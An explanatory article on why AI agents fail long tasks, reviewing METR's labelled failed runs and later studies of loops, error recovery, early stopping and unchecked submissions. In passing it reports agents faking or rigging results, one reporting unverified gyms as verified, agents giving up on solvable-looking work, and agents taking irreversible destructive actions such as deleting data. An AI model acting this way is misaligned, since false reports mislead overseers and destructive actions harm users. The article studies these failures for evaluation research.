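# Why AI agents fail long tasks: METR's findings on error recovery and unchecked work

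## What METR measured and how it classified failed runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next command based on that result. The model cannot execute commands itself, so a program called the scaffold gives it tools, runs its commands, returns the results and accepts its final answer. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A transcript is the full record of a run, including every command, every error message and any reasoning the model wrote down.

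A run ends in a submission when the agent judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). A grader then checks the submission, and most benchmarks report only a pass or a fail. An agent that misreads the task in its first minute gets the same zero as one that writes a working program and then breaks it with its last edit, so researchers have to read the transcripts to find out why agents fail.

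METR is a research group that tests what AI models can do without human help. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is better known for proposing to measure agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In a much smaller exercise in the same paper, METR read 63 failed runs and sorted them by cause.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's 170 tasks came from three sets: 97 from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people anywhere from a minute to about 30 hours; the seven eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench; and SWAA, 66 single-step questions that a software developer answers in seconds. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent:

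P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, which METR takes as the geometric mean of the successful human times. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of h to t matters, so going from ten minutes to twenty reduces an agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

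The horizon was about 39 minutes for o1 and roughly eight and a half minutes for GPT-4 1106. Horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long across models, which would put o1's near eight minutes. In the fit, METR weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so tasks in large families count less, because an agent that can build one crossword can probably build another.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated estimates, describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. o1's horizon of 39 minutes is therefore not the time o1 spends working, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate also does not apply to each task individually. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes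 and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates for weaker models are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger suite of 228 tasks and lowers the estimate for GPT-4 1106 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

AI agents clearly succeed less often on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the short post that accompanied METR's paper, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. But a curve fitted to these results doesn't show why agents fail, because it would look the same whether the cause was bad plans, missing knowledge, endless loops or carelessness at the end.

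### The 63 failed runs

To learn why the agents failed, Kwa and colleagues selected 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and 32 by o1, a late-2024 model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. They read each run and gave it a single label.

| Label | What happens in the run | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | The plan could not have worked, or the chosen tools could not have carried it out | 4 | 6 |
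| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | The agent slips in arithmetic or logic at a crucial step, and the run fails because of it | 6 | 7 |
| Premature task abandonment | The agent stops midway and submits a nonsensical answer, or one it has not checked for correctness | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | The agent keeps doing what has not worked, such as running a command that produces the same error, without trying another approach | 12 | 2 |
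| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

Repetition was the most common fault in the older model's failed runs, at 39%, but accounted for only 6% of the newer model's. Abandonment rose from about a quarter of failures to half. Kwa and colleagues treat the drop in repetition as quantitative evidence that models have become better at adapting to their mistakes, but they are more cautious about the rise in abandonment.

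The paper reports no significance test for these counts, but they are enough to run one. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this wide if both models were equally prone to the fault. For the fall in repetition, from 12 of 31 failed runs to 2 of 32, the two-sided p-value is about 0.002, or about 0.01 after correcting for the five rows one might have tested. For the rise in abandonment, from 8 of 31 to 16 of 32, it is about 0.07. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall in repetition, but it could account for the rise in abandonment. The true share of abandonment among o1's failures could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

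The rise is also partly arithmetic. Each failed run gets one label, so when one label's share falls sharply, the combined share of the others has to grow. Excluding the runs labeled as repetition, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's remaining 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's remaining 30 (53%). These samples are too small for that difference to mean much.

Even the evidence on repetition is slightly weaker than Fisher's test indicates, because the test assumes independent runs. Agents' results within a family of similar tasks are correlated, which is why METR down-weights large families in its horizon fit. Several loops on near-identical tasks would provide less evidence than the same number on unrelated tasks.

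The two faults together account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures (65%) and 18 of o1's 32 (56%). METR attributed nearly all the other failures to bad plans or bad reasoning.

### Harder tasks and a different scaffold

Even if the fall in repetition is real, it doesn't show that o1 itself was better at changing course, because other things besides the model also differed in METR's comparison.

The two models failed on different sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues sampled each model's own failures, and o1, whose horizon is more than four times as long, passes many of the tasks that the weaker model fails, so its remaining failures are on harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why o1 abandoned so many tasks, the other being some peculiarity of o1 itself. An agent might well give up early on a task far beyond its ability and persist on one it can almost do. Comparing the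 two models' failures on the same tasks would help to separate these explanations, but the published counts are not matched by task.

The scaffolds also differed, which matters a good deal for this fault. GPT-4 1106 ran in modular-public, a very simple scaffold in which the model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits or reaches a usage limit. METR ran o1 in a different scaffold, triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, to add variety. The model then scores all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average score.

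Triframe could break a loop without any change in the model. In modular-public, a model inclined to retry a failed command retries it, while in triframe the retry is one of six candidates, at least some of which are likely to be different, and the model gets two chances to mark it down. METR switched scaffolds because o1 and its predecessor, o1-preview, seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from the environment. METR had therefore given the newer agent extra help with nearly the same skill that the table appears to measure.

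METR later compared five models on the original tasks when it moved its evaluations from its own platform to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old platform, and METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to scaffolding, including prompts. The estimated time horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. Scaffolding may therefore have contributed to the drop in repetition from 39% of failures to 6%, though effects of this size on overall success do not show that it could cause the whole drop.

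### The contractors' reading

A second exercise in the same paper gives better evidence that the models themselves changed. Kwa and colleagues sorted their task families by the expertise involved and looked for kinds of task on which newer models did much better than older ones such as GPT-4. They chose five groups: training machine-learning models, reverse engineering compiled programs, cybersecurity capture-the-flag puzzles, tasks that depend on an agent's awareness of its own limitations, and tasks that require defeating an opposing strategy. Contractors then read every run by every model on every task in these groups and noted possible reasons for the improvement and the weaknesses that remained.

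Some of METR's findings concern basic skills. The GPT-3 model davinci-002 could not keep to the required format for calling a tool, even after a reminder. GPT-4o could, but it sometimes used a separate command to write each line of a script, where o1-preview edited the file. Newer models also interpreted instructions more sensibly. Asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o in one run searched only among buildings completed that year, while o1-preview included all those completed by then.

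The contractors found that early models often looped or piled new errors on old ones and that recovery improved from GPT-4o onward, which agrees with the table on repetition. Their reading also helps with the scaffold problem, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in modular-public, the same simple scaffold as GPT-4 1106. If they looped less, six-way scoring cannot be the reason. This part of the paper has examples but no counts, so it supports the direction of the change but gives little evidence of its size.

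All the models had difficulty telling whether their work was correct when they had no test or answer checker. They also guessed before looking things up. In one task, a local document described the API (the set of requests that a program accepts), but agents typically made up requests and opened the document only after an error. In another, they had to open a file in an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard *file* command, which would have identified the encoding.

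None of this can establish what limits agents in general, because METR chose the groups for showing improvement. A family of tasks that every model from GPT-3 to o1 failed would show no improvement, so it would never have reached the contractors. Those are the families where one would most want to look for a general limit.

### One label per run

A single run can also fit several of the labels. Two of them, planning and reasoning, name an error that may come early in a run. The other two describe how the agent behaved after something went wrong, or as it stopped. An agent might misread a file format, build a plan on the misreading, run the same broken command a dozen times and then submit a guess. That run could go in any of the four categories, and the choice determines whether it counts as evidence about reasoning or about persistence. Kwa and colleagues publish no rule for such cases and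 no figure for how often two labellers agreed.

Another problem with the abandonment label is that it covers both nonsensical answers and possibly sensible ones that the agent never tested. According to METR, these failures often came from agents that submitted before they had looked at all the code or information they needed. It is unclear how many of o1's 16 were near misses that a single test would have caught. The way runs end may also make such cases more visible. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, but submitting too early on an HCAST task is an exception, because an agent can fix a bad edit on its next step but can't fix anything after it submits.

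Kirgis and colleagues have since proposed standards that call for a written rubric, labels checked against human annotators, a count of each behaviour in successful runs as well as failed ones, and no causal claims without an experiment. The count in successful runs is the most important one missing here. METR labelled only failures, so the table doesn't show how often o1 submitted unchecked work that happened to be right. Shares of failures also don't show how often a behaviour occurs per attempt. For example, if o1 failed half as often as GPT-4 1106 on some set of tasks, and the failures were divided as in the table, the two models would have abandoned about the same number of runs.

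The labels also don't separate a limit of the model from a fault in the set-up. In earlier guidance on getting the best performance out of a model, METR (2024) asked evaluators to make this distinction by classing failures as "spurious" if they are easy to fix and "real" if they have no obvious fix. When an agent stops early because its prompt includes nothing about checking, the failure may be spurious. Sometimes the task is at fault. People had completed each of METR's tasks at least once, so none was impossible, but METR later removed 15 and revised 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or openings for agents to cheat. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts, about a hundred times METR's sample, and looked for refusals and broken tools as well as the models' own failings.

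METR did not choose the 63 runs for the length of their tasks. The shortest HCAST tasks take a person about a minute, and GPT-4 1106, with a horizon of eight and a half minutes, would be expected to fail more than half the time on tasks that take a person a quarter of an hour. Its 12 loops may therefore have come largely from short tasks. Kwa and colleagues give only the totals for each label, which can't show whether either fault grows more common as tasks get longer.

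## Repeating failed actions and recovering from mistakes

The loops METR found in 12 of GPT-4 1106's failed runs, but only 2 of o1's, can arise from the way agents normally work. A model's only record of earlier steps is its context, the text it receives as input, which contains the task, its earlier commands and their output. When a command fails, the scaffold adds the command and the error message to the context, and the model uses this text to generate its next command. Because the model was trained to produce likely continuations of text, a failed command in the context can make a similar command more likely. If that command also fails, the context then contains two failures, which can make a third similar attempt more likely.

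To get out of the loop, an agent has to notice the error, find its cause and choose a different approach. It can fail at any of these steps.

### Two debugging runs

Kwa and colleagues describe two runs on a task that involves debugging a small amount of Python, one by GPT-4 Turbo and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both models used METR's simple modular-public scaffold, so the scaffold doesn't explain the difference between them.

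GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, which caused syntax errors. It evidently detected that something was broken, since it tried many times to fix the file, but it never found the cause and eventually gave up.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) first added code in the wrong place. It then tried several times to make the change with *sed*, a command-line tool for editing text, and got indentation errors and duplicated methods. Its messages show that it had found at least part of the cause, an old *save* method still in the file, but it kept trying to patch the file. It recovered by rewriting the whole file.

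The two runs show that an agent can see an error, and even partly understand it, without changing what it does.

### Why an error message may not be enough

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, reports that the agent solved 42% of its tasks in the standard set-up and that 31% of its failed actions were byte-for-byte copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not reduce the repetition.

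Deleting the failed step from the context was even worse. Deletion restores the exact text from which the model produced the failed command, so the model is likely to produce it again. Quoting the failed command in a warning also makes the model more likely to repeat it. The context therefore has to change after a failure by more than the addition of the failed action.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain loops either. *DeLoop* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents not to repeat themselves, finds that loops persist even when the scaffold gives the model summaries designed to preserve its past actions.

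### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own errors lead to more errors. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of a set of common words a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns.

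Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a single old error can't account for the decline. To find the cause, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

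Larger models were better at handling long tasks but no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, two very large models without reasoning, were close to perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors planted in it rose.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did much better. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. The set-up also drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may think about each turn afresh.

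An agent repairing a program usually has to think about its earlier attempts, and the evidence on how well models do this is less encouraging. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Most open-weight models lost roughly 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems after seeing a single wrong draft. GPT-5's score changed much less after one wrong draft, ranging from a one-point gain to a six-point loss across four sets.

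Performance still dropped when the prompt explicitly labeled the draft as wrong. Some models recovered once they had worked out for themselves that it was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B still performed much worse than it did with no draft. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to an arithmetic puzzle and found that attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than attempts made without one. The drafts came from a few open-weight models, so most of the models tested were responding to another model's error. Still, reasoning seems to reduce the influence of errors in the context without reliably removing it.

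Giving a model the correct information can work where a warning does not. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, number a long series of records, and at about step 100 secretly raised the number in its history by ten. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 trials. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20. Sinha and colleagues improved performance by showing the model only its most recent turns, which their task allows because only the latest total matters. A real agent rarely has anyone to tell it the correct state, and it often needs the older history.

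Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. I would not rely much on these figures, because the categories they searched include overlong plans and misjudged progress, and they acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct on such tasks is subjective.

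### What happens after a first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of recovery in more realistic work. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 from TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal; 565 from SWE-bench, where they fix reported problems in real software; and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. The paper calls the TerminalBench work "computer use", though it involves no clicking on screens. The TerminalBench and SWE-bench agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and three open-weight models, so the rates below describe an earlier generation of agents.

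A step counts as a mistake if it is a decision that changes the state of the task, is wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues also took labels for every step from existing datasets and checked them.

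Language models, rather than people, assigned some of the labels. They read an agent's reasoning after a mistake to judge whether the agent had noticed it, and they also sorted the mistakes into types.

| Finding | Result | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solves the task after a first mistake | 30.5% of runs with a mistake | People located the mistake; the benchmark graded the outcome |
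| The agent never acknowledges the mistake | 38.5% | Model judges |
| The agent carries on without correcting it | 72.6% | Model judges |
| The agent fails to recover, never notices and carries on | 13.7% | Both |
| A step is wrong after a correct step, or after a wrong one (software) | 3.0%, or 40.4% | Human-checked step labels |
| The same for computer use | 5.3%, or 58.1% | Human-checked step labels |

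An agent counts as having recovered if it still solved the task after a mistake. The 30.5% recovery rate pools different kinds of tasks, so it depends heavily on the mix. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks, and about three-quarters of the runs with a mistake came from computer use. If those runs had been split equally between software and computer use, the recovery rate would have been about 45%.

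In the last two rows, a step was about 14 times more likely to be wrong in software, and 11 times in computer use, if the previous step was wrong. This doesn't prove that one error causes another, because some tasks are harder than others and wrong steps would cluster in the hard ones even if each step were independent of the last. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence of causation because they planted errors deliberately, but they used a far simpler task.

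The model judges classified many errors as consequences of earlier ones. The share of errors that were not consequences of earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Repeated actions were among the most common mistakes, and the judges usually attributed them to a problem several steps earlier. Some of the runs that METR labelled as repetition may have started the same way. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes. The judges agreed fairly well on broad families of error like these (kappa 0.66) but poorly on specific types (0.30), so the finding about repeated actions is less reliable than the one about reasoning and planning errors.

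First mistakes also don't account for all failures. In 588 failed runs, about 43% of the total, the annotators found no single decisive error.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Software agents' reasoning did not identify the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they usually solved the task anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but still failed the task in most cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. In software, a failing test exposes an error the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms the fix. In the terminal tasks, an agent may know something is wrong but have no good way to check whether its fix worked.

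Noticing a mistake, at least as the model judges measured it, made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered. Within each kind of work, the recovery rates of agents that noticed and agents that did not differed by no more than two percentage points. When agents did notice, it was usually because the environment had printed an error. They caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

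Feedback is a plausible explanation for the gap between software and computer use, but nobody has tested it here, for example by removing the tests from the software tasks and seeing whether recovery falls. The tasks also differ in other ways. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in computer use and step 14 in software, which left the computer-use agents with less correct work to build on. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and domain differences "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

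Agents can't undo some mistakes. In a safety audit, a model judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files and deleted data, and rated 75% of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 runs that the benchmarks scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which judge did the audit.

### A verifier that picks the best run

Another model might find the mistakes that agents miss in their own work. To test this, Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 of the runs. They asked six large models to name the step where each failed run first went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer use, at 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the error about half the time in both categories.

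They then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or incorrect. It learned first from written analyses that matched the known labels, and then through reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues rewarded it with the product of two rates, the share of correct steps it recognizes (R_c) and the share of incorrect steps it catches (R_i). Most steps are correct, and a model that approves every step gets R_c = 1 and R_i = 0. The product gives that model zero, whereas an average would give it 0.5. They also added a smaller reward for judging the run as a whole correctly.

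The researchers collect several runs on the same task, have Scout score each one and submit the run with the highest score. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench. The first gain is the most impressive, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so it amounts to seven or eight more solved. The 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified is Claude Opus 4.6's score, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% there with a single attempt.

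Scout finds a run that went well among several finished ones. It doesn't make an agent better at recovering from mistakes, and it can't help if every run failed. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also interrupt an agent at its first mistake, but they did not test that.

### Training agents to recover

A more direct approach is to train the agent itself on examples of recovery. *DeLoop* looks for places where an agent repeated an action and later got out of the loop. It trains the model to prefer the action that worked over the repeated one, without a person having to label the steps.

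Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, use a more elaborate method. They began by measuring how well Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, recovers without help on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. A model judge found errors in 84% of runs. The agent corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. This is the same family of reasoning models that was unaffected by past errors in the adding task, so resistance to self-conditioning is clearly not enough for recovery. (The 14% is not comparable with the 30.5% of Rahman and colleagues, who counted a run as recovered if the agent solved the task.)

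ReflectPO lets the agent attempt each training task several times. It then looks for points where identical attempts diverge and end with different rewards, and for loops where the agent returns to a recent sequence of actions and results. A stronger model reads the relevant part of the run and writes a hint about what to check or change. The training system restores the environment to its saved state near the divergence or loop, inserts the hint and lets the agent continue. If the new ending earns a higher reward than the original, training makes the new actions more likely. This update leaves the hint out of the context, so the agent has to learn to act that way without it.

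In one example, an agent had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan on an account held in dollars. It entered 20,000, and the tool accepted the figure without returning an error message. The agent then noticed the mistake in its own reasoning and changed the limit to $2,857.14.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method, and 42.8 for the best of the other methods tested. Recovery rates, again according to a model judge, stayed about the same with Reinforce++ and rose only slightly with ReflectPO, by 2.5 points for individual errors and 2.7 for whole runs. ReflectPO also reduced the number of errors the agent made, so the higher score can't be due to better recovery alone.

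Li and Cai also tested the parts of the method separately. About half of the four-point gain over Reinforce++ came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, without any recovery examples. Adding examples from diverging attempts brought the score to 45.27, and also adding the loop examples brought it to 45.36. The loop examples alone added about one point.

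## Stopping early and submitting unchecked work

METR classed 16 of o1's 32 failed runs as premature task abandonment. The label covers three behaviours with different causes, and Kwa and colleagues don't say how many runs showed each one. A fourth behaviour, cheating, can look much the same to someone who sees only the final submission.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | What might prevent it |
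|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Stops work on a task it has not solved | A scaffold that keeps the run going |
| Answering too soon | Guesses without looking up information it needs | A wider search before answering |
| Submitting untested work | Hands in a finished-looking solution without checking it | A test, if one is available |
| Claiming unearned success | Knowingly presents a faked or rigged result as real | Monitoring, and graders the agent can't tamper with |

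Cheating has to be treated separately from the other failures. An agent that cheats may have checked its work well, so telling it to test more would not help.

### Why submission is the critical step

Submission ends the run, so a check just before it is the agent's last chance to notice a mistake and recover from it.

How much a check helps depends on what it can detect. Suppose the work is correct with probability p before the check, the check exposes an existing error with probability d, and the agent repairs an exposed error with probability r. Then:

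P(success) = p + (1 − p) · d · r

If p is 0.5, d is 0.8 and r is 0.5, checking raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. If the check exposes only one error in ten, the chance rises to 52.5%. An agent that always checks but has no good way to detect errors will therefore do little better than one that never checks. The formula assumes that checking never leads the agent to break correct work.

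Some scaffolds let the agent keep working after it submits an answer. In its transcript study, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents hacking puzzles whose solution is a secret string called a flag, and let them submit as many flags as they liked. An attempt ended only when the agent found the right flag, filled its context or used 2.5 million tokens. Submitting a flag was an easy way to test a guess, and submissions made up 80% of one model's tool calls. Newer models tended to submit less often, even though they solved more of the puzzles.

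### Giving up

Three of the institute's nine models, which it calls A1, B2 and B3, eventually gave up on some puzzles even though they had no way to end the run. They said the task was impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress without issuing another command. The scaffold answered each such message with an automatic prompt to continue. A1 once replied with a long resignation letter that began "My dearest friend", and B2 thanked the user and said goodbye.

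The institute had another language model scan the messages from ten puzzles that none of the nine models solved. In the transcripts of B1, B2 and B3, it tagged between 20% and 60% of messages as ones where the agent said the task couldn't be solved, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never wrote such messages. Since no model solved these puzzles, the agents that gave up might have failed anyway. This fits one of METR's explanations for o1's high count, that its remaining failures were on harder tasks.

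People give up too. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their pay scheme gave human contractors a reason to guess quickly or drop a hard task, because they could earn more by moving on to the next one. METR left failed human attempts out of its estimates of task length partly for this reason.

The best evidence that an agent's set-up affects when it stops comes from OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the replications into 8,316 requirements, which the agents could not see. A language model graded each requirement, and an agent's score is the weighted share it met.

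In the standard scaffold, an agent could stop at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) frequently stopped early, reporting either that it had completed the replication or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues then built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop early and prompts the model to work through the task piece by piece.

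| Model | Score when it could stop early | Score with IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The scores of o1 and o3-mini rose a lot, so the standard scaffold had understated what both models could do. Claude had less to gain because it rarely stopped early. Its score fell, probably because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, as Starace and colleagues suspect. IterativeAgent changed both the prompts and the stopping rule, so the experiment can't show how much of o1's gain came from having to continue.

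Making an agent keep working also helps only up to a point. When Starace and colleagues extended o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36, its score rose only to 26.0%. On the papers they tracked hour by hour, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

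PaperBench tested models from 2024 and January 2025. Later models seem to give up less. The newest ones in the UK AI Security Institute's sample, which runs to May 2025, rarely gave up on hacking puzzles. But this persistence doesn't show that a model checks its work, because the agent can see from the puzzle itself when it has the right flag.

### Answering before looking

One of METR's tasks gives the agent a folder of documents and asks how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". Kwa and colleagues found that o1 often searched the files for the phrase "AR report", got no match because the document is called the "ARA report", and then guessed. The model succeeded in 34% of runs.

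METR then gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the mention of the AR report from the question. People took 53 minutes on this version, up from 24, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. With no phrase to look for, o1 searched more broadly and found the report more often. The comparison covers only about a hundred runs, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. Still, the transcripts show that o1 went wrong in the original version by giving up after one failed search.

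When METR's agents guessed at API requests, they checked the manual after getting an error. But if an agent guesses a number in a report and gets it wrong, no error prompts it to check the number before submitting.

### Tasks without cheap feedback

"Blackbox" and "symbolic regression" are two of the hardest METR tasks for their length. In both, the agent has to work out a hidden function, and each probe of the function uses up resources it needs. The agent can easily confirm that its formula fits the values it has already seen, but many formulas fit the same few values, and only a new probe can tell them apart. A meaningful check therefore uses far more resources than a unit test, which a programmer can rerun after every edit. Rahman and colleagues found that agents seldom notice a mistake until the environment prints an error, which suggests that this problem is not confined to puzzles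 about functions.

Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness to see whether such features matter more generally. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical benchmark task, and gave each task one point for every feature it had. The features include giving the agent no way to check its answer, requiring it to seek out information it could not already know, making irreversible mistakes easy, and not fully explaining the scoring in the instructions.

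On HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. The average score across both sets was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. On this fit, agents' success rate on a task that scores 8 would be about 39 percentage points lower than on a task of the same length with the average score. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is above the range they measured.

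The result is limited evidence about verification because the score adds up all 16 features, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from the lack of a check. The score explains about a quarter of the variation that task length doesn't. Kwa and colleagues also chose the features partly because they expected them to be hard for current models, which would exaggerate the relationship. In the AR report task, the renamed files made the work messier for people but easier for o1.

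Agents have improved at similar rates on cleaner and messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. Messy tasks remained harder, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on them had plateaued.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Agents also submit wrong answers when they already have evidence that the answers are wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require searching the web. In 68 of the runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried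 on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues also labelled the symptoms of each failure, allowing several labels per run. They found missing or incomplete verification in 44 runs, incorrect verification in 44 (some runs had both), and premature termination in 22. A check could go wrong because an agent accepted an invented fact, repeated its original reasoning or verified an answer to the wrong question, so adding a verification step would not have fixed all of these failures.

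The 88% figure comes from a sample that contains only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent heeded a warning and went on to succeed. It therefore does not show how often agents ignore warnings in general. Claude read and labelled the transcripts, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human readers. Contradictions are also easier to spot when one already knows that the answer is wrong.

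Some answers that look premature come from the scaffold rather than an agent. Wang and colleagues ran a simple text search of the full collection and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only the end of such a run could easily have blamed the model for guessing.

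### Passing a test can still leave the work unfinished

An agent can run every available test and still submit inadequate work, because tests cover only part of what makes the work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with a full human review, which it calls holistic evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

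METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge into the project. Of the four that passed, one still had a fault in its core function, three had inadequate documentation and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time the maintainers took to do the original work.

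Fourteen of the 15 submissions also lacked adequate tests for major parts of the code. The agent may have tried out its code informally, but it had not written the tests that would have caught later errors.

These are very small numbers from one early-2025 model in a basic scaffold. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR's reviewers were not the maintainers. This scoring difference matters for the comparison with abandonment: automatic scoring can count such a submission as a success when human reviewers would consider it unfinished. METR's time-horizon tasks use automatic scoring, so the 63 failed runs could not include work that passed the grader but fell short in these ways.

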